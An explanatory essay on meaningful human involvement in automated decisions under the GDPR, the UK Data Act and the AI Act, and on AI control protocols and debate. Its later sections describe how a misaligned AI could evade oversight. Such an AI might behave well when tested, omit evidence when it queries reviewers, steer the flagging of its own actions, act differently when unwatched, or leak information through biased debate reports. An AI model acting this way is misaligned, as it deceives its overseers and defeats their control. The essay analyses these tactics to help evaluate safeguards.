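OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and asked it to delete some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It added that the lenders make the actual decisions. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse declined to order SCHUFA to do more, so OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was already an automated decision under Article 22.

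The CJEU considered three conditions:

1. *There must be a decision.* The term is broad enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.
2. *It must rest solely on automated processing.* SCHUFA's software calculates the score automatically from personal data, so this condition is met.
3. *It must affect the person significantly.* The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low, so this condition is met too.

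The CJEU therefore held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The court also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score to OQ, and the bank generally couldn't, because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated it.

A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling depends on the finding about how banks use the scores. The same score might not be a decision if lenders treated it as one minor factor among many.

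The CJEU didn't find that SCHUFA had broken the law. It left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether a German provision on credit scoring authorised the practice and met the GDPR's other requirements. Without a valid legal basis, SCHUFA would be violating Article 22. The Wiesbaden judges had serious doubts about the provision, partly because it regulates the use of scores but not their calculation.

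### Would more questions have helped SCHUFA?

Chiodo and colleagues instead say that the bank was supposed to use the score in its own judgment, which is an endpoint action, but deferred to the score so completely that the bank "slipped back" to trivial monitoring. In their account, the court therefore found that SCHUFA had violated Article 22. They argue that an involved interaction would have prevented this.

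The ruling doesn't support this account. The CJEU left open whether there was a violation, and it never assessed whether the bank's staff exercised any judgment. It found the process solely automated because of what happened at SCHUFA, before the bank received the score. The banks' reliance on scores mattered only for the third condition, the effect on the applicant.

The account also conflicts with the classification. A bank that can lend despite a low score has a choice even if it never uses it, so its role isn't trivial monitoring. If the process is only SCHUFA's calculation, it contains no human, so it isn't trivial monitoring either. One could count only the answers that banks tend to give and say that the bank slipped into trivial monitoring, but the class would then depend on people's behaviour.

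More questions might have helped, depending on who answered them and when. Chiodo and colleagues suggest that the system could ask the lender whether an applicant's postcode is relevant, or what information should replace a missing credit history. If a lender's employee thought about such questions while the software was calculating the score, SCHUFA could argue that the score was no longer solely automated. But an employee could give the same answers for every applicant. Chiodo and colleagues reply that some questions don't allow a simple yes or no, though they concede that an algorithm might be able to answer all of them.

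A simpler remedy would have been for lenders to rely less on the score. A bank could examine income, savings and existing debts itself, and sometimes lend to people with low scores. If enough banks did this, the third condition might not be met, even without SCHUFA asking anyone questions.

### When judges examined the reviewers

Dutch courts examined the quality of human review in a case brought by Uber drivers. Uber had deactivated their accounts because it suspected fraud. It argued that software only flagged suspicious behaviour and that employees then investigated and made the decision. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held in several of the drivers' cases that Uber hadn't shown the employees' role to be much more than symbolic. The drivers also had no chance to give their side before they lost their accounts.

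In the process Uber described, an employee could choose between deactivating an account and leaving it active, so the process would be an endpoint action. The judges did not consider that choice or the presence of staff sufficient. They required Uber to provide evidence that someone had actually considered the case.

### British law since 2026

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* made the change and has been fully in force since 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone.

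The Act also reverses the default by generally allowing organisations to automate significant decisions, with tighter limits mainly for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. They must inform people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. An office could therefore lawfully use the confirmation screen for many claims if it treated the awards as automated and provided these safeguards.

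A different test applies to the intelligence services. Their decisions are entirely automated only if nobody has an opportunity to "accept, reject or influence the decision". The opportunity to accept or reject is enough, so a decision with trivial monitoring is not entirely automated under this test. Parliament put two standards into one section, and the classification describes the difference fairly well.

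The requirements for "meaningful" human involvement are still partly unsettled. The ICO published *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) as a draft on 31 March and consulted on it until 29 May. A new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's role and powers on 30 September, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). On 13 November, the Commission's report *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming".

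According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a person must have real influence over a decision before it takes effect, and the "authority, discretion and competence" to alter it. The regulator has already applied this interpretation to recruitment, where the evidence suggested that employers' software was often making the decisions. Most employers thought the software only supported decisions, because managers looked at candidates' scores and chose whom to take forward.

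In one of the ICO's case studies, software rates each candidate red, amber or green. The manager can read every candidate's answers and has been trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on the green candidates, reviews some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classifies the rejections of red candidates as solely automated, even though a human issues them.

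All candidates go through the same software, and the manager could advance any of them, so the computation tree has the same form for each. But the ICO treats the decisions about green and red candidates differently because it considers what the manager did in each case. It expects meaningful involvement for every candidate, including those with low scores.

Two other kinds of human work don't count as involvement in a decision. The first is helping to configure the scoring, as psychologists and managers often do. The ICO says this happens too long before any decision about a particular person. The second is reviewing a decision after it has been made. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* calls this "human intervention", a safeguard for people affected by an automated decision, and distinguishes it from involvement in taking the decision. A housing office's automatic refusals are therefore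 still automated decisions, even if applicants can appeal.

An organisation also has to identify the decision correctly before checking whether a human was meaningfully involved in it. In an example from the ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026), a hospital's software sorts incoming patients by urgency. If the hospital uses that order without meaningful human involvement, the sorting is an automated decision, even though patients presumably see a doctor later. As in the SCHUFA case, human involvement at a later stage doesn't necessarily stop an earlier automated step from counting as an automated decision.

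### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to risk. The uses it lists as high-risk include recruitment, credit scoring and decisions on eligibility for essential public benefits. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, in order to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

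The article lists what overseers must be able to do, as far as this is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's relevant abilities and limits, and monitor it;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene or stop the system, so that it halts in a safe state.

These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

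Chiodo and colleagues argue that trivial monitoring can't be "effective" because the human has no influence on the result. But Article 14 explicitly includes stopping the system, and the measures it requires depend on the system's risks and context. Its requirement that the system halt in a safe state resembles Carey and Everitt's condition of caution.

Overriding an output requires more control than blocking it. An official who can block a partial award but can't replace it with a full one has only some of the powers Article 14 lists. Stopping a system that decides benefits leaves someone without money, so Article 14 probably requires some way to reach a different award. That could be a menu, an interview, or a supervisor's power to change awards within an hour, and the text doesn't specify which.

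### More questions or a prepared overseer?

Chiodo and colleagues want regulators to name the three classes in their guidance and to recommend at least endpoint action and preferably involved interaction. They argue that existing guidance gives developers too little practical help. An official who sees only a finished credit score can't tell whether religion or ethnicity affected it, and so can't protect the applicant's rights. If the system prompts the official for answers along the way, the official may notice that it is using information it shouldn't.

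Naming the classes in law would have a practical advantage, because a developer could check for real queries before anyone uses the system, while rubber-stamping becomes visible only afterwards. The British government could do this under Article 22D, which lets it specify by regulation, subject to Parliament's approval, which cases count as meaningful involvement. But a rule that counted questions would be easy to satisfy by splitting one choice into two, and the red candidates' rejections would pass a rule that required only one real query.

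Baum and Laux, by contrast, think the wording of Article 22 most naturally requires a human *in* the loop, while Article 14 requires a prepared overseer *on* the loop. They conclude that a good overseer under Article 14 may protect people better than someone who approves every decision under Article 22.

On this reading, adding questions doesn't create oversight. If the welfare interview had 20 questions instead of two, the official would do more of the work but still couldn't judge the program as a whole any better.

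Discrimination is a good example. Suppose the program refuses 300 of 1,000 claims from one group and 200 of 1,000 similar claims from another. An official answering questions about one claimant can't see this difference, but an overseer with the totals can. The overseer might not know, however, that a claimant's brother has stopped sending money, which the official could discover during the interview. More questions can help with errors in single cases, but someone has to look at many cases to find the errors that show up only in the totals.

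Baum and Laux contrast Articles 22 and 14 more sharply than the law does in practice. Regulators and the judges in Amsterdam already require more under Article 22 than a person's presence. Article 14 also contains a rule that puts people in the loop. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as facial recognition in a public place, until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Baum and Laux could reply that these two people take part in the decision rather than oversee it, but the legislators put the rule in the article on human oversight.

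Their interpretation is still useful for most of Article 14, which focuses on what overseers understand and can do. When one person must both approve decisions and oversee the process, they suggest reducing the resulting bias by showing that person where their judgment differs from an independent benchmark, or by having someone else review the results over many cases.

### Deciding what the human is for

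Both readings assume that a regulator knows what it wants the human to achieve. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue that lawmakers often haven't worked this out. Lawmakers notice that an algorithm lacks something humans have, such as compassion or common sense, and add a human to supply it. They overlook the new problems that combining humans and algorithms creates, such as difficult handovers and misplaced trust. The paper calls this mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at".

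Crootof and colleagues use police facial recognition to show that a human might serve many purposes. An officer who reviews a match could correct errors, including those that affect women and people of colour more often. The officer could also take over when the system fails, add a human touch, be accountable for mistakes, or slow the system down so that the police use it less.

Different purposes call for different designs. If the aim is to slow things down, trivial monitoring is enough, such as a confirmation screen with a five-minute delay. Correcting errors requires good photographs, training and time. An officer who is supposed to treat a suspect with dignity probably needs to speak to them, and answering questions from the software is no substitute. It therefore makes little sense to recommend involved interaction before deciding what the person should accomplish.

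Crootof and colleagues criticised the 2021 draft of the AI Act for dividing duties between those who build a system and those who use it, which left nobody responsible for how the human and the machine worked together. Users had no duty to train overseers, give them authority or prevent fatigue. Article 26 of the final Act partly fixes this by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The final Act also requires overseers to "properly" rather than "fully" understand the system, which is more realistic.

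Even formal authority to overrule an algorithm may not be enough to give a person control. Crootof and colleagues describe American doctors who must consult an algorithm's risk score before prescribing opioids. The algorithm's maker insists that the score doesn't replace the doctor's judgment. But a doctor who prescribes to a patient with a high score risks prosecution, so overruling the score may be too dangerous.

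### What a company could show a regulator

The GDPR requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they comply. What they would need to demonstrate depends on the reading:

| Reading | What has to be true | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chiodo and colleagues | The person's answers affect which outcomes are possible | A map of the process and test runs in which only the person's answer changes |
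| ICO | Someone with authority really considers each decision | Review times and changed decisions for each score band, workloads, and reasons recorded for individual cases |
| Baum and Laux | A prepared overseer can detect problems and intervene | The overseer's training and powers, the data they see, and records of exercises and interventions |
| Crootof and colleagues | The person can do a specific job | A written purpose, and measurements that fit it |

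A company could produce the first kind of evidence before launch, but it wouldn't reveal that managers ignore the red candidates.

The ICO's approach requires records of what people do, but average review times can be misleading. Suppose a manager handles 1,000 applications, spending five minutes on each of 100 green candidates, one minute on each of 200 amber ones, and three seconds on each of 700 red ones. The average is 44 seconds per candidate, which might look acceptable for a short questionnaire, although 70% of the candidates got almost no attention. Reviewers can also easily inflate their times by leaving a file open.

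Managers may also change few decisions because the software was right. Inserting known errors here would mean adding fictional candidates with excellent answers and a red rating, then recording how many the managers advance. If they advanced 18 out of 20, that would be much better evidence of real review than a policy requiring them to read every application.

To test the overseer under Baum and Laux's reading, the company could let a simulated version of the software reject suitable candidates from one group more often, then measure how long the overseer takes to notice and stop it. The managers might pass their test while the overseer failed this one, or the reverse. A company that uses AI for recruitment in the EU may need both kinds of evidence once the high-risk duties apply, because Article 22 concerns the individual decision and Article 14 concerns the oversight of the system.

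## How should human involvement be judged when the AI may work against its overseers?

The tests a company might run for a regulator assume that its software's mistakes are accidental. An AI system could also cause harm by pursuing aims its developers didn't intend, perhaps because its training rewarded the wrong behaviour. Such a system might behave well during a test, or present its work in a way that gets reviewers to approve it.

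A *control protocol* is a set of rules for running an AI system, meant to keep outcomes safe even if the system works against its overseers. The rules may specify which actions need a person's approval, which programs check the rest, and what happens after an alarm. People are often part of the protocol, so anyone evaluating it needs to know how much safety the people add.

### A machine the developer doesn't trust

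Chiodo and colleagues assume that the developer builds the machine in good faith and that the machine questions an unpredictable person. They list machine failures such as hallucinations, overfitting and reasoning errors, which can all happen without any attempt to mislead.

In a control protocol, the developer relies on the person and distrusts the AI. We can write the process as $P^{f,g}$, where $P$ is the rules and the trusted software, $f$ is the person's answers, and $g$ is the AI's behaviour. The developer writes $P$ without knowing exactly what $f$ or $g$ will be.

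A computation tree then describes the process for only one possible AI. If $g$ changes, the questions, their order and the outcomes that follow each answer may also change. The same protocol can therefore be an involved interaction with one AI and contain no real query with another.

The AI may also know more about $f$ than the developer does. An AI that can predict a person's answers can choose the question that will get the answer it needs. The program that sent "1+1=2" to an official for every claim it had already approved did this in a cruder way.

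Suppose the housing office gives an AI agent access to its files and payment software. The agent asks an official whether a claimant's injury rules out work. It attaches a medical report from January that supports answering yes, but leaves out one from June that describes a full recovery. The query is real, because the official's answer determines which awards remain possible. But the official is likely to answer yes only because the June report is missing.

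*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) tested a similar situation with human advisers. In a set-up called consultancy, an adviser who had read a text argued for one answer to a question about it, and a judge who couldn't read the whole text chose the answer. The judge always had the final say, yet dishonest advisers persuaded judges to choose the wrong answer 40% of the time.

Chiodo and colleagues ignore the stop symbol "!" when they look for real queries, which is also a problem here because the main purpose of a control protocol is to block harmful actions. If the agent offers a choice between two payments that would both go to the wrong account, the query is real, but the only safe answer is to stop.

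A better requirement is that the person can always reach an acceptable outcome. Let $S$ be the set of acceptable outcomes, including "no output" if stopping is safe, and let $G$ be the set of AI behaviours the office wants to guard against. Let $v$ be the point where the AI consults the person. For every $g$ in $G$, there must be an answer $a$, possibly "!", such that

$$R_g(v_a) \subseteq S.$$

Here $R_g(v_a)$ is the set of outcomes that remain possible after answer $a$ if the AI follows $g$. This is close to Naumov and Tao's idea of securing an outcome, and it shares the limitation that the person must also know which answer to give.

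The computation tree is still useful for a first check. If no answer the person gives changes what follows, and stopping doesn't either, the person adds no safety and the evaluator need not study their training or attention. If some answer does change what follows, the evaluator has to examine factors the classes leave out, such as that training and attention.

### Five questions for an evaluator

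For a person to prevent a harmful action, the action has to reach them, they have to recognise it from what they see, and the system has to obey their refusal. They also need enough time, and the action must be one that would otherwise have gone ahead. These conditions lead to five questions:

1. Who chooses the cases the human sees?
2. Who words the question?
3. Does the answer bind what is then done?
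4. How many questions can the human answer with care?
5. What changes if automatic approval replaces the human's answers?

In software built around AI agents, a machine often helps determine which cases a human reviews. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes several ways a review can start. The application's specification can require one at a fixed checkpoint. An agent can also request one when it is uncertain, but the orchestrator, the component that coordinates the work, decides whether to pass the request to a human. The orchestrator can also start a review itself, for example because costs are rising. Of these, only the fixed checkpoint doesn't depend on a machine's judgment about when to involve a human.

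*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, describes triggers that halt an agent when it handles sensitive data, is about to do something irreversible, or has low confidence. If the agent reports its own confidence, a system that may be working against its overseers helps decide when someone checks it.

A trusted program can word some questions without the agent's help. For a payment, it can copy the amount, recipient and account number from the pending transaction. This is harder for a change to 500 files, because an official needs a summary that someone or something has to write. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a warning about attacks that use harmless-looking summaries to exploit reviewers' automation bias.

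A reviewer's answer is binding only if the system waits for it and then follows it. *Agent-Native Applications* describes a review that pauses the action, shows the reviewer the context, records the decision and continues accordingly. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls the exchange "notification rather than control" if the agent has already done something irreversible before it asks. Trusted software also has to enforce the answer and block other routes to the same result, because the agent could ignore a refusal that it merely reads.

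The reviewer's options matter less than whether the system has to follow the reviewer's decision. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, Amazon's Bedrock Agents has one mode that lets a user approve a proposed action and another that lets the user change its details or add information first. The second mode really queries the user, while the first may not. But neither would provide much protection if the system could carry out a different action from the one the user saw.

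The decline in attention among Anthropic's testers shows why the number of approval requests matters. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models this effect by comparing a guard that sends a reviewer five requests with one that sends 300. A malicious action late in the longer sequence gets through because the reviewer is used to clicking "Approve".

The question about automatic approval is the replacement test, with a complication. Rerunning past cases keeps the machine's behaviour fixed, but an AI that works against its overseers might behave differently if it knew that nobody was checking. Suppose an official reviews 2,000 payments and rejects none. The replacement test gives a score of zero, even if the agent avoided harmful payments only because it expected a review. To measure this effect, the evaluator has to let the AI respond to the new rules, writing $g_f$ for its behaviour under human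 review and $g_a$ for its behaviour under automatic approval, and compare

$$P^{f,\,g_f}(x) \quad\text{with}\quad P^{a,\,g_a}(x).$$

The evaluator can never be sure of having seen the worst the AI can do, so a good result in this comparison is weaker evidence than a bad one.

### Three ways to spend five hours

The housing office could have an official approve every action, review only the actions that a program flags, or review a random sample. To compare these designs fairly, suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions a day, ten of them harmful, and the official has five hours to review them. They can spend 18 seconds on each action or six minutes on each of 50. Assume that they recognise a harmful action 10% of the time after 18 seconds and 80% of the time after six minutes, and that each action they review is held until they answer. These figures are invented to show what the comparison depends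 on.

| Design | Harmful actions the official sees | Time per action | Harmful actions stopped, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 10 | 18 seconds | 1 |
| 50 flagged actions, if the flags include 70% of the harmful ones | 7 | 6 minutes | 5.6 |
| 50 flagged actions, if the flags include none of the harmful ones | 0 | 6 minutes | 0 |
| 50 random actions | 0.5 | 6 minutes | 0.4 |

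Chiodo and colleagues classify a system by its shortest path. Under that rule, all three designs count as trivial monitoring if a refusal only ends the action. Yet the average number of harmful actions stopped ranges from 0 to 5.6 across the three designs. The five questions explain these differences better than the rule does.

When an official must approve every action, the agent can't keep any action from the official. But it may still influence how the work is divided into actions, and a harmful plan can consist of steps that each look harmless. The agent often writes the approval requests too. The official's decision is binding if the software waits for it, but the official has only 18 seconds to decide. Replacing the official with automatic approval would let through one more harmful action a day, assuming the agent's behaviour stayed the same.

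**Review of flagged actions.** The result depends mostly on the flagging program. If it flags a fraction $s$ of the harmful actions, the official stops $10 \times s \times 0.8 = 8s$ of them on average. This beats approving every action if $s$ is above 12.5%, and a random sample if $s$ is above 5%. A decent flagging program easily passes both thresholds when errors are accidental. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports research in which targeted review detected about 15% more than reviewing everything, at the same low rate of false alarms.

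An AI that can influence the flags could push $s$ towards zero, and the official would receive 50 harmless cases a day without knowing what was missing. The flagging program may also be an AI model, one that reads the agent's actions and reasoning. In the UK AI Security Institute report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

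*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) develops methods for consulting an expert as rarely as possible while keeping the fraction of AI errors that go unaudited below a chosen limit. The methods use a "confidence score", which can be any signal of how trustworthy an output is. An evaluator would need to know whether the AI can affect that signal, and whether the limit still holds if it does. The limit also counts all errors equally, although one irreversible payment may matter more than 100 badly worded letters.

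An official may review a random sample of an AI agent's actions. The agent can't steer harmful actions away from the official if a source of randomness outside its control picks the sample only after the agent has committed itself. It may still influence how those actions look.

Sampling works much better against repeated harm than against a single disaster. If each action has a probability $p$ of review and the official recognises a harmful action with probability $d$, the probability of catching at least one of $k$ harmful actions is

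$$1-(1-pd)^k.$$

With $p = 0.05$ and $d = 0.8$, the chance of catching the agent at least once is 4% if it takes one harmful action, 34% if it takes ten and 98% if it takes 100. If the official can shut the agent down after catching it once, reviewing a small sample may limit the damage from an AI that misbehaves often. But if one action can do irreparable harm, a 4% chance of stopping it is far too low.

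The office could also combine designs, for example by reviewing 40 flagged actions and ten unflagged ones chosen at random. If the flags missed every harmful action, the official would find one about every 12 days. That is slow, but an official who reviewed only flagged actions would never find any.

### Replacing approval with automatic checks

*Externalization in LLM Agents* treats an agent's level of autonomy as a setting that an organisation can change for each task and tool. Many developers now choose settings that require very little human approval. In *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, Macedo (2026) studied 50 published "loops", reusable instructions that give a programming agent a goal, a way to check its work and a rule for when to stop. In 35 of them, the main check was automatic, such as a test with a definite result or a rule about the text. Eleven relied mainly on an AI model's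 judgment, and only one on a human checkpoint.

Macedo prefers automatic checks because they are reproducible. Human reviewers, unlike these checks, also get tired and can be persuaded by an agent's misleading summary. But the checks cover only what their designer thought of, and an agent that knows the test may pass it without doing the job properly. Like the housing manager who sets a minimum score, the person who writes the loop may have no fork in the computation tree for a single run.

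Checking only the finished work may not make up for this. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs can't reliably catch an agent's errors, and that people need to assess what it does while it is running. The *Singapore Consensus* cites evidence that experienced users, who approve more actions automatically, also interrupt their agents more often. Interruptions have an advantage over approval requests because the user decides when to look and the agent doesn't word the question, but they work only if the user notices a reason to interrupt.

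### How AI debate uses human judgment

*AI debate* researchers have also modelled a person as an oracle, but they ask how few answers the human has to give for the verdict to be correct. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems whose work is too complicated for people to judge directly. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a human judges between them.

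*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) is the starting point for the oracle version. It considers a set of instructions $M$ that takes $T$ steps to carry out on an input $x$. Some steps require human judgment, which the oracle $\mathcal{O}$ supplies. Debater A claims that the answer is yes, debater B disputes it, and a verifier with limited time decides who wins. The debaters can use their training to predict human judgments, but only the verifier's questions go to actual people.

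In the simplest version of their main result, the debate works as follows:

1. A writes down every step of the computation and its result.
2. B points to one step that it says is wrong.
3. The verifier checks only that step, asking a human if it requires judgment.

If A's final answer is wrong, at least one of its steps must be wrong, and an honest B can find that step by following the same instructions. If all of A's steps are right, any challenge fails. The honest debater therefore wins whatever the other one does.

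Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this works for any problem that $M$ can solve in $T$ steps. The honest debater needs time proportional to about $T\log T$, only a little more than solving the problem takes. The number of questions for humans stays constant however large $T$ is, and a dishonest debater can't win even with unlimited computing time.

People sometimes judge the same case differently, so the paper also allows for random answers. Its example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. A has to exclude studies with clear methodological flaws, and says there is a ¾ probability that a human would find such a flaw in a particular study. If B challenges this, several people judge the study, and A wins if the fraction who find a flaw is close enough to ¾.

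The number of answers then depends on how sensitive the final result is to small changes in people's judgments. If changing the probability of each judgment by at most $\varepsilon$ changes the probability of the final answer by less than $K\varepsilon$, the number of answers grows with $K^2$. It doesn't grow with $T$, but it can be enormous. For $K=1$, the constants in the published protocol require

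$$192 \times 150^2 \times \ln 100 \approx 20 \text{ million}$$

answers to settle one disputed step. A better proof might need far fewer, and the computer-checked version of the theorem uses different constants. Still, an organisation that read "constant" as "a handful" would be badly mistaken.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits of the input and the debate a judge has to inspect. For an input of a million bits, about 20 are enough for any problem that debate can efficiently decide, and the judge generally can't manage with fewer. Each bit is 0 or 1, so if a judge inspects $\ell$ bits and chooses each one in light of the earlier ones, there are fewer than $2^\ell$ different bits the judge could ever inspect. If the right answer can depend on any of the million input bits, $2^\ell$ must be at least a million, so $\ell$ must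 be at least 20. This result applies to bits that are definitely 0 or 1, and the paper leaves open how questions about human values would affect the total.

The theorems also rely on assumptions that may fail in practice. The 2023 results apply only if people could check the whole argument themselves given enough time. They don't cover people who are consistently wrong about some questions. A dishonest debater might produce an argument so convoluted that the honest one would need an impractical amount of time to find the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) addresses this last problem under additional assumptions.

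Evidence from real debates is limited. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, judges were right 84% of the time after hearing two humans debate, compared with 74% after hearing one human adviser. When AI systems took these roles, judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with a single adviser, so debate had no clear advantage. The AI results date from 2023, and today's models are much stronger, which could help both honest and dishonest debaters.

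### A correct verdict with a biased argument

In September 2026, *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* identified a problem that remains even if the verdict is correct. A debater usually has many ways to win honestly, and can choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. In a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe, for example, a debater could prove that it is while selecting evidence that suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage. The judge may then form a view about the cause, even though the debate was only about safety.

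The paper analyses this mathematically for the version of debate with random human answers. In each round, debater A reports a probability, and small errors are acceptable because nobody can estimate it perfectly. A can therefore shift each report slightly in a direction that depends on some hidden fact. If the shift $\Delta$ is small enough, A's chance of winning stays almost the same, but over $T$ rounds the information available to the judge grows at least in proportion to $\Delta^2T$, up to a maximum. If A halves the shift, it needs four times as many rounds to convey the same amount of information.

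As a partial remedy, the paper lets B challenge a consistent bias over the last $W$ rounds as well as an error in a single round. Because random errors tend to cancel out over many rounds but a steady bias doesn't, the smallest detectable bias shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{W}$. A window of 100 rounds can therefore reveal a bias one tenth as large as a single round can. The verifier has to do more work to check a longer window, and the guarantee covers only this kind of steady bias.

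The theorems measure how much information the debate contains about the hidden fact, not whether a human judge would notice that information or change their mind because of it. But they give a reason to doubt that more interaction always means more human control, since each exchange is also an opportunity to influence the human.

### Few reliable answers or many influential ones

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes the aim of debate as solving broad classes of problems "while using few queries to the human-judgment oracle". Chiodo and colleagues instead want a system to make more real queries. They worry mainly about people who have no say in a decision, while debate researchers worry about people who can't check everything and might believe a false argument.

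Applying the five questions to debate shows where its protection comes from. An opponent with a reason to expose A's mistakes chooses the case, which is safer than letting A choose. The protocol fixes the form of the question, although the debaters supply the arguments. The human judges only one step, and that answer determines who wins. If approval were automatic, every challenge on a matter of judgment would fail, and A could claim almost anything at those steps.

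Debate would nevertheless rank low in Chiodo and colleagues' classification, because the verifier does not query a human if B accepts A's argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also intend human answers to be used mainly in training. Once the system is in use, no human takes part, and users trust A's output unless B points out a flaw.

Human judgment can still affect steps that people are never asked about. In the caffeine review, A has to predict how people would judge every study, because B could challenge any of those predictions. If people had stricter standards, A would have to exclude more studies, even though people might examine only one. The computation tree has no forks for the studies they don't examine, so counting real queries misses this influence. The influence depends on the debaters predicting people's judgments accurately and on B making the challenge.

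Debate works only when a procedure that people accept can settle the question. When human answers vary randomly, the 2023 theorem applies only if following the whole procedure would give the same answer more than two thirds of the time. The housing office might use debate to check whether an award follows from the rules and the evidence. But if the evidence supports a full and a partial award equally, or officials disagree about whether the rules are fair, B may have no wrong step to find, and someone with the authority to decide must still do so.
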